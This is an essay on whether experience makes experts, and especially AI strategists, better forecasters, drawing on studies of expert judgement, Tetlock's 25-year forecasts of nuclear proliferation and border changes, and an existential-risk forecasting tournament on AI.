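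The tasks on Shanteau's good list tend to be repetitive and predictable, and people who do them get feedback. They usually concern things rather than human behaviour, and can be broken into parts. These features often occur together, so we can't tell from the lists how much each one matters. Still, Singularity strategy has few of them. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) applied Shanteau's list of features to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala both worked at institutes that study Singularity strategy, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that people expect such predictions to contain errors.

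Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, reviewed work on experts who predict things such as how applicants will do or whether prisoners will reoffend. According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), they concluded that in some fields training improves prediction but professional experience does not. In some kinds of clinical assessment, for example, graduate students beat novices, but practising professionals did no better than the graduate students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lung lesions.

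If strategy works the same way, newcomers might gain a lot from the 500 pages Muehlhauser wanted them to read, and much less from the following ten years of experience.

Camerer and Johnson attribute experts' poor predictions partly to rules in which the effect of one fact depends on another. An admissions officer, for example, might count good grades only when the test scores are also good. Six facts can form 15 pairs, so an expert can nearly always find some combination that explains a past case, but the explanation often fails on the next one. Strategists reason like this when they say that enhancing human intelligence is good unless it speeds up growth, and that faster growth is bad only if it brings AI forward more than it helps safety. Such a rule may be correct, but strategists can't check it against outcomes the way an admissions office can check its rules against later students.

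*Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (Luchins, 2012) describes a study in which pathologists examined tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded its features, and rated how severe each case was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival, so the pathologists had noticed the right features but weighed them badly.

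This is close to what Wei Dai feared about strategists. They can't use the same remedy because they have no outcome data comparable to the patients' survival times, which the researchers needed to find the right weights.

Another remedy works without knowing outcomes. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It weighted the test scores as the clinician did, but applied those weights the same way every time. Strategists could try this on questions that come up often, such as which research projects to fund. It would make their judgements more consistent but would not correct badly wrong weights.

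### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives people quick, clear feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is late, ambiguous or misleading. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) gives weather forecasting as an example of a kind environment, because forecasters learn within a day whether it rained and then try again. In a 1977 study, it rained on 90 percent of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90 percent chance of rain. In many other kinds of judgement, people who say they are 90 percent sure are right about 70 percent of the time.

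Hogarth's best example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which hospital patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, which taught him to trust a skill he didn't have. Strategists could be misled in a similar way. Suppose one predicts a race to build AI and persuades a rich donor to fund a new competitor before others get ahead. The race then happens, partly because of the prediction.

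Incomplete feedback can also mislead. Managers see how the people they hired turn out, but not how the rejected candidates would have done, so they can't tell whether they chose well. The Singularity Institute had this problem with newcomers, because Muehlhauser's staff gave up on most of them and never learned what they might have contributed.

Strategists most often get feedback from other strategists, in the form of praise, citations and job offers. Burgman and McBride tested such opinions by asking experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings poorly predicted actual performance. A strategist may therefore learn from years of praise how to impress colleagues without developing better judgement.

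### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

Philosophy closely parallels Singularity strategy. Philosophers spend years learning to argue carefully, but like Singularity strategists, they rarely see whether their conclusions were right. If argument alone made intuition reliable, philosophers' intuitions about standard problems should be steadier than other people's.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups moral dilemmas in different orders. The order makes no difference to what is right, but it changed the philosophers' answers about as much as the comparison groups'.

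Three years later, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. The study tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person read two stories in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, somebody can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a person in front of it or by dropping the person through a trapdoor. Participants rated how good or bad each action was.

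Twenty-four percent of those who read about the switch first gave switching and pushing the same rating, compared with 45 percent of those who read about the push first. In the trapdoor version, the figures were 46 and 70 percent. Philosophers were not clearly less affected by the order than the other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who gave both actions the same rating rose from 26 to 56 percent with the change of order. Among the other philosophers it rose from 42 to 52 percent, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

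Another part of the experiment tested the effect of wording. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, although the outcomes described were the same.

| Share who chose the gamble | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
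| --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Most of the philosophers (62 percent) said they already knew about this kind of effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of all participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long over the cases, but order and wording affected them just as much.

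The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the change may be reasonable, because people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that this should affect the second case as much as the first, but people's answers to the second moved towards what they had chosen in the first. Experts should also have known that the numbers were exact.

Horvath and Wiegmann's later paper, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five effects of this type on moral philosophers and laypeople. The effects were smaller among the philosophers overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a story about diverting a shark, wording that referred to saving or killing significantly changed only the laypeople's answers. Horvath and Wiegmann conceded that this result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several effects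 at once. The philosophers may have a small advantage, but it is far smaller than a chess master's advantage over a beginner.

These experiments measured quick reactions to short stories, so they don't show that months of work leave people equally biased. A strategist who compares two plans for months can reword the question in several ways and notice when the answer changes. The results still count against trusting a strategist's intuition about how to weigh a long list, because the order in which they learned the items might affect the judgment.

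Philosophers seem to be better at judging arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. In another study, philosophers did better on simple maths problems with an intuitive but wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. This may be partly because good reasoners choose philosophy. A 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a standard reasoning puzzle.

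### Feedback on each part of a strategist's work

A strategist's work includes tasks with very different feedback, so the two conditions have to be checked for each task.

| Task | What the strategist can learn from | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing the literature | The texts themselves, and corrections from people who know them | Minutes to weeks |
| Spotting a bad argument | Counterexamples, replies and failed proofs | Hours to years |
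| Predicting technical progress | Test results and new AI systems | Months for the next steps, perhaps decades for the Singularity |
| Predicting what governments do | Laws, budgets and treaties | Weeks to years, but not yet for a Singularity |
| Judging which plan is best | The results of the plan people chose, but not of the others | Decades, if ever |

Experience should clearly help with the literature, and often with arguments too, at least where other people can show that a step is wrong.

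Technical forecasting is a mixed case. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they don't. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom predict when such a problem will be solved, because they know insights are hard to foresee. Predicting AI could be even harder, because the hypothesis was at least clearly stated, whereas nobody knew which insights AI would need.

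Strategists can improve their forecasts of technology by writing down predictions for the next year or two and checking them. Companies now release new AI systems every few months, so this practice is much easier than it was in 2012. Armstrong and Sotala recommended similar methods, such as splitting a large question into parts and practising on related tasks that do provide feedback. The overconfidence Kahneman described is a danger here, because someone who correctly predicts next year's AI test scores may become too confident about what will happen once AI is smarter than people.

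Governments are harder to learn from, because no two crises are quite alike and officials often hide their reasons. Shanteau listed intelligence analysts, who do similar work full time, among the experts who perform poorly. In one study, the wording of the disease problem affected them even more than it affected college students. A strategist might learn how long a committee usually takes to pass a bill, but that would be little help in predicting what a president would do on hearing that a rival country was about to build a superintelligence.

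On present evidence, judging which plan is best meets neither condition for experience to produce skill. Nobody knows whether the cues people use, such as how far ahead the leading developer is, reliably indicate which plan will work. Even if they do, strategists haven't yet seen the outcomes they would need to learn this.

Kahneman and Klein differ somewhat on when to trust intuition. In a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein said that major business decisions lack highly reliable cues but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuition, provided they then examine it. Kahneman was warier of intuition about problems that are unique or nearly so. His caution seems the better guide to Singularity strategy, because choosing one is much closer to unique than buying a company, which executives have at least seen others do many times.

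### Argument as feedback

A defender of experienced strategists can reply that people also learn from argument. If a critic finds a contradiction in a plan, its author learns of a mistake without waiting for the Singularity. Larrick and Feiler similarly say that groups can test ideas through debate as well as through experiments and data. A strategist who has taken part in hundreds of such debates has been corrected many times.

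Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper contained a mistake that could be found without waiting for AI to arrive. The paper reported that AI experts' predictions of when AI would arrive looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had reached a prediction, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. They agreed that the finding was a mistake. The correction took four years and left open whether experts predict better.

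People can learn from argument something that they fail to learn from outcomes. The course notes *Expertise* describe a 1991 experiment in which 72 business students played 20 rounds of a bidding game. In the usual version of this game, a company is worth a random amount between $0 and $100 to its owner, and 50% more to the bidder. The owner knows what the company is worth to them and accepts any bid of at least that amount.

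If you bid $60, the owner will sell only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, so a company you buy is worth $30 to them on average. It is worth $45 to you, so you lose $15 on average. The same reasoning applies to every bid above zero, so the best bid is zero. Only 5 of the 72 students learned this, although they saw the result of every round. About a third of accepted bids make a profit, which makes the lesson harder to notice. Twenty rounds may also be too few to learn it from results, though a person can work it out by reasoning without playing any rounds.

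Failed research can also correct strategists' expectations. If strategists expect an approach to AI safety to be easy, and several able teams try it and get nowhere, they should change their minds. Success is harder to interpret, because a method that works on today's systems might not work on a superintelligence.

Argument is much less useful for finding out whether starting assumptions are right than for finding inconsistencies between them. Suppose a strategist gives a plan a 60 percent chance of success, but also says that it needs three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance. The chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so a critic can show that the strategist has made a mistake before anyone knows how the plan turns out. But if the strategist corrects the total to 34 percent, and a second strategist gives each step 90 percent and the whole plan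 73 percent, both sets of estimates are internally consistent. Argument may turn up evidence about the separate steps, but if it doesn't, the two can disagree indefinitely.

The same limit applies to weighing considerations. A newcomer could learn through argument every consideration that a strategist knows and still often be wrong by weighing them badly, as the earlier example showed. The pathologists had the same problem, since they noticed the right features but weighed them poorly.

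Some errors also survive because everyone in the debate shares them. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, although they had plenty of opportunity to argue about it. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently about the stars and still make worthless predictions. Strategists have better grounds for their predictions than astrologers because they use evidence from economics, computing and history. But if they all wrongly assumed, for example, that one project would get far ahead of the rest, they could spend years improving plans that depended on that assumption.

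Klein's premortem is a method for drawing out objections that a group might otherwise suppress. Before a project starts, the group's members imagine that it has failed badly, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman liked the idea, but guessed that it would usually lead people to adjust a plan rather than drop it. Strategists could easily use it to help find weaknesses that somebody in the room could already imagine, but they wouldn't learn from it how likely each one was.

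People can also correct only the arguments they see. Only colleagues could see MIRI's unwritten reasoning, and those who already agreed with it were less likely to look for mistakes. Publishing the reasoning would fix this. It would also reduce the need to defer to the strategists, because a newcomer could learn much of what the strategists had learned from the debate by reading the argument and the objections to it.

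## Long-range forecasts scored after 25 years

Most of the forecasts Philip Tetlock collected from political specialists covered the next one to five years. A few covered the next 25 years, about as long as a strategist might wait to learn whether a plan had worked, and Tetlock could not finish scoring those until 2022.

### Specialists forecasting up to five years ahead

Tetlock published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports a total of 284 participants and 28,000 predictions. A typical question offered three options, such as whether a ruling party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority, and participants gave each option a probability.

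In the book, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011). Many people have wrongly cited the book as proof that experts predict no better than chance. Tetlock recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, used it to cast doubt on the experts who disagreed with him.

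That average covers two groups. The people Tetlock called "hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, were unusually sure of it, and did worse than random guessing. The "foxes" drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves. They did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the simple algorithms too, so Kokotajlo's statement that all the specialists lost to the algorithms was a little too harsh.

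Random guessing was also harder to beat than it sounds, because the researchers had already reduced the future to three options, and someone who assigns each a one-third probability can't be badly wrong. Berkeley undergraduates did worse than the experts, according to a summary by Collins, also titled *Expert Political judgment*.

The experts in the book had worked in their fields for 12 years on average, but Collins reports that neither extra years nor forecasting on their own subject made them more accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reprinted the scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. The table below converts them into percentages. "Short" means one or two years ahead, and "long" usually means three to five.

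| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists, short | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists, long | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists, short | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists, long | 14 points | 13% |

Accuracy in this project declined as forecasts looked further ahead, but Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected from Tetlock's later statement that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". At three to five years, the specialists still predicted about 13 percent of the variation, whereas random guessing predicts none. At that range, they no longer had the small lead over people from other fields that they had on shorter-range forecasts.

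### The forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Few people expected forecasters to show any skill over 25 years, so Tetlock had asked 25-year questions only occasionally. Muehlhauser later pressed for an analysis of the answers, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published one as *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They picked slow-changing variables to give the forecasters a fair chance.

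For each country on a list of possible nuclear powers, the participants estimated the chance that it would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and back this up with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

Thirteen people took part in 1988. Four counted as experts on nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries) because they said a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons. Of the 34 participants in 1997, eleven counted as proliferation experts and nine as border experts, this time based on their own ratings and whether they had written about the subject. The rest were highly educated generalists.

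India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. India was only on the 1988 list, while Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions about the next 25 years, a base rate of 12 percent. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23 percent.

The table compares the Brier scores (lower is better) with the score for always predicting the base rate for that period. Nobody could have known that base rate in advance.

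| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The proliferation experts clearly did better than the generalists. The border experts did slightly worse than the generalists they were compared with, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

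The proliferation experts raised fewer false alarms than the generalists, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected experts to exaggerate the dangers they studied. When experts gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists. Over 25 years, the experts gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average chances of 71 to 75 percent, while the generalists gave them little more than 50. The experts also gave most countries that never built a bomb lower chances than the generalists did. Iran was an exception, which the experts put at 52 percent and the generalists at 46.

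The experts' accuracy also lasted. If you pick one case where a country went nuclear and one where it didn't, their five-year forecasts gave the higher probability to the right one about 98 percent of the time, and their 25-year forecasts did so 97 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The generalists' figure fell from 93 to 89 percent. On borders, it fell from about 86 to 75 percent.

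This is surprisingly good for forecasts made at about one country a minute. But the evidence is thin. There were only 15 proliferation experts across the two years, and their successes involved only three countries, two of which, India and then Pakistan, tested within the same year. The study's statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, year and time span as separate questions, so it probably makes the result look firmer than it is.

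Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They relied on participants' own accounts of their expertise. They also chose slow-moving topics in a fairly calm period, so the results don't show how well people forecast in general. Participants could only answer in steps of 10 percent, and the instructions told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10. As a result, 65 percent of answers were zero, and nobody can tell a forecaster who meant 4 percent from one who meant one in a million.

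In the study, a simple average of everyone's forecasts beat most individual forecasters on both topics and at every time span. On borders, the generalists' average was slightly better than the experts'. An outsider in 1997 who couldn't tell which forecasters were best would have done well to defer to the average.

### Why expertise helped with bombs but not borders

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind nuclear proliferation is better developed than the science behind border changes. A country that wants a bomb has to meet engineering requirements that follow from physics, and an expert can find out how far it has got. Political science has no comparable list of requirements for a border to change.

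*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, adopts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's idea that expertise should help most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everybody already knows them. Border changes have too many different causes, and hardly anyone is an expert on secession in both Canada and Sri Lanka.

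Poast's explanation, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, is that people who follow the news overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon but can understand a border dispute without technical training. This may be part of the reason, but Treisman's explanation fits the forecasts better. If borders were simply easier for generalists to understand, we would expect them to have forecast border changes well. But when a border did change within 25 years, the generalists had given it a 41 percent chance on average and the experts 37 percent.

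One participant's reasoning from 1997 survives. This person wrote that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deter them. Sanctions would not overcome nationalism in South Asia and North Korea, the participant argued, and North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb (it tested one nine years later). In the Middle East, Israel and the United States were watching. The forecasts suggest that most of the experts reasoned this way and most of the generalists did not. The generalists may have assumed that a threatened country with enough money and technology would build a bomb, which would explain why they gave Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia higher chances than the experts did.

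Tetlock and colleagues think that four questions might capture most of what the experts knew: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or aid could persuade it to stop. They want to test whether such a checklist can turn generalists into "instant experts". If it can, people would have good reason to read what the experts wrote down, but much less reason to defer to them.

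The result still gives some support to experienced strategists. In 1988 none of the experts could have learned from how their own 25-year forecasts turned out, because hardly anyone makes such forecasts and keeps the answers. But they could study what other countries had done. Sweden had started a weapons programme and given it up, and by 1997 Brazil, Argentina and South Africa had done the same. The experts probably learned from cases like these, but strategists have no past Singularities to study.

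### If history had gone slightly differently

Forecasts are scored against the one history that happened, which depends partly on luck. Tetlock and colleagues therefore asked what the scores would have been if some events had gone the other way. For proliferation, they and others they consulted found only one alternative outcome at least moderately plausible, that Iran had built a bomb. The experts' lead would then have been slightly larger, because they had given that outcome a higher probability than the other forecasters had.

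They also rescored the forecasts for a hypothetical wider arms race, in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya acquired nuclear weapons as well. Everyone's scores became much worse, and the experts' lead shrank slightly. In their later reply they were more pessimistic, writing that the lead would quickly disappear if a nuclear Iran set off further proliferation in the Arab world and beyond.

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts put it at 5 percent over ten years and the generalists at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 for the 10- and 25-year forecasts together. If somebody had used one before 2007, the generalists would have scored better, at 0.73 against 0.85.

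Until a disaster happens, the forecasters who think it least likely always have the best scores. If it does happen, the Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes the most dismissive forecasters little more than others who thought it unlikely. Someone who had said 1 percent would score 0.98, and someone who had said one in a million would score almost 1. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. These two forecasters would then score 4.6 and 13.8.

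### How risk adds up over time

Long-range forecasts often start from a risk per year, and people make mistakes when they convert it into a risk over decades. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of avoiding war in one year is 0.99, so if the years are independent, the chance of avoiding it for a hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. The chance of at least one war in the century is therefore about 63.4 percent. In general, if the risk in each period is *f*, the total risk over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

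Some people add the yearly risks instead and conclude that war is certain within the century. Adding is nearly correct over short periods, giving 10 percent for ten years instead of 9.6, but it greatly overstates the risk over long ones. Other people in effect average the yearly risks and give the whole century 1 percent. Someone who thinks of a government as "aggressive" may do this without noticing, because the word describes the government equally well over five years or fifty.

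The participants avoided the worst of these errors. The researchers took each five-year forecast and worked out what the formula implied for the longer periods. If the risk is steady, a person who says 20 percent for five years should say 36 percent for ten and 67 percent for 25. On average, the answers were about 8 percentage points from the formula and about 10 from simple addition. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10 percent or more gave figures that were too low for the longer periods, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first answer. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula, though this could be due to chance.

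The coarse scale caused trouble here too, because it could make consistent forecasts look inconsistent. A forecaster who believed the risk was 4 percent over five years had to write down zero. If the risk stayed steady, the right answer for 25 years was 18 percent, which rounds to 20.

Applying the formula in reverse gives the yearly risk that a long-range forecast implies. The table shows the yearly risks implied by the average forecasts of nuclear war.

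| Period | Experts' forecast | Implied risk per year | Others' forecast | Implied risk per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The experts' averages fit a steady risk of roughly half a percent a year. The generalists' averages imply that the risk falls over time, which may be the same error of staying too close to the first answer.

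But disagreement can produce this pattern even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose half of a group thinks the risk is zero and the other half thinks it is 2 percent a year. Their average for a single year is 1 percent, but their average for the century is 43 percent, not the 63 percent that a constant risk of 1 percent a year would imply. The same is true of one person torn between the two views. The formula only works as it stands if you know the yearly risk, and people forecasting an unprecedented event usually don't.

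### Why most older forecasts can't be scored

Before the 25-year results came out, Muehlhauser reviewed other evidence to help Open Philanthropy judge how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. There were plenty of old published forecasts, but he found it hard to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it included no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another from the same year was that automation would progress by 2000 from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a computer that beats people at chess would count as a high-IQ machine.

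Precise forecasts could be hard to check too. In 1967 someone predicted how many Americans aged 14 and over there would be in 2000. The two sources researchers found for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Muehlhauser cites a case from a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in which American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba in 1961 had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Muehlhauser also seldom found a baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people from the time. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies ever checked the results.

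Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it was also flawed. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecaster correctly described the network of deep-space antennas that would exist in 1985, but they marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years because the network already existed in 1972. They also marked down a forecast that 55.2 percent of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. This was quite close to the true figure of 58.5 percent, but the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

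This leaves the 25-year study as some of the best evidence available, despite its small size. The review also suggests that strategists who wanted outsiders to be able to check their judgement later should have been writing down precise claims with probabilities and dates since 2000, and getting some intelligent newcomers to answer the same questions.

### Events with no base rate

The question about nuclear war is the one in the 25-year study that most resembles Singularity strategy. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, so the participants had no useful frequency to start from, and their answers depended heavily on their general view of the subject. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave war a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.55 for the next ten years and 0.77 for the next hundred. Some correlation is expected, since someone who thinks deterrence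 is fragile already thinks war is fairly likely. But the same view did not correlate with their forecasts of proliferation, where they had past cases to go on.

Even after 25 years, the outcome may be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we will never know whether the true risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years would have been 28 percent at a risk of 5 percent a year, and 88 percent at half a percent. So 25 years without nuclear war favour half a percent over 5 percent by only about three to one, and someone with good reasons for believing the higher figure could reasonably keep believing it.

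Some questions that strategists ask resemble the questions about proliferation. Which countries or companies could build the most powerful AI systems in ten years depends partly on chips, electricity and skilled staff, and someone who has studied these closely may well forecast better than someone who reads the news. I expect this advantage to be much smaller for questions about how governments would react, which are more like the border questions. Neither proliferation nor borders is a good guide to what a superintelligence would do.

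Strategists' most important claims are also conditional, about what will happen if people follow one plan or another. Poast gives an example of why such claims are hard to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to the wars of its past, though he said in a footnote that he was assuming the end of NATO. Western and Central Europe's major powers have not fought each other since, but NATO expanded, so the forecast was never tested. Poast thinks it was quite accurate. That is too generous, because Europe might have been peaceful without NATO too.

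## Forecasting tournaments on AI and existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity's survival, including AI. About half were superforecasters, generalists whose good records came from questions about events no more than about two years ahead. The others were domain experts, typically people who studied such threats at universities, research labs and think tanks.

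### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, and everyone forecast again.

The organisers advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy, and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored well if they were close. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cites evidence that people who do well at this also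 make good short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they make good long-range ones.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
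| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The groups were much closer on nuclear war.

The superforecasters still gave lower figures than the experts when asked to assume that advanced AI would arrive, so doubts about its arrival do not fully explain their lower figures. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the world just as deeply. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent.

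Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. An institute employee expected the tournament's participants to be less affected, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but I still trust the direction of the gap between the groups more than the exact figures.

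### Four months of debate

The organisers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked mainly for evidence that supported their existing views, and felt freer to do so when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. It found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

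We would expect this if opinions drift without feedback. But extreme long-range forecasts can also be consistent with moderate short-range ones. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities should expect a few fairly ordinary years first. The superforecasters also faced no near-term risk of embarrassment, since nobody will soon be able to show that 0.38 percent was too low.

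Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details.

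The experts' median forecast may not represent what AI researchers in general believed. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and wondered whether to defer to the tournament. He could not find a flaw serious enough to dismiss it, but the superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey described them, did not convince him, and he lowered his estimate only to 20 or 25 percent. He joked that he was following the participants' example, since neither group had deferred to the other.

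### The first 38 results

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
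| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The strategists Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also publicly given odds on an Olympiad gold.

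On each question, the experts gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because language models improved at everything at once, and a person who underestimated that trend would have missed all four. The evidence for the experts is therefore probably closer to that of a single question than to the ratio of about 65 to one that we would get by multiplying the four results as if they were independent.

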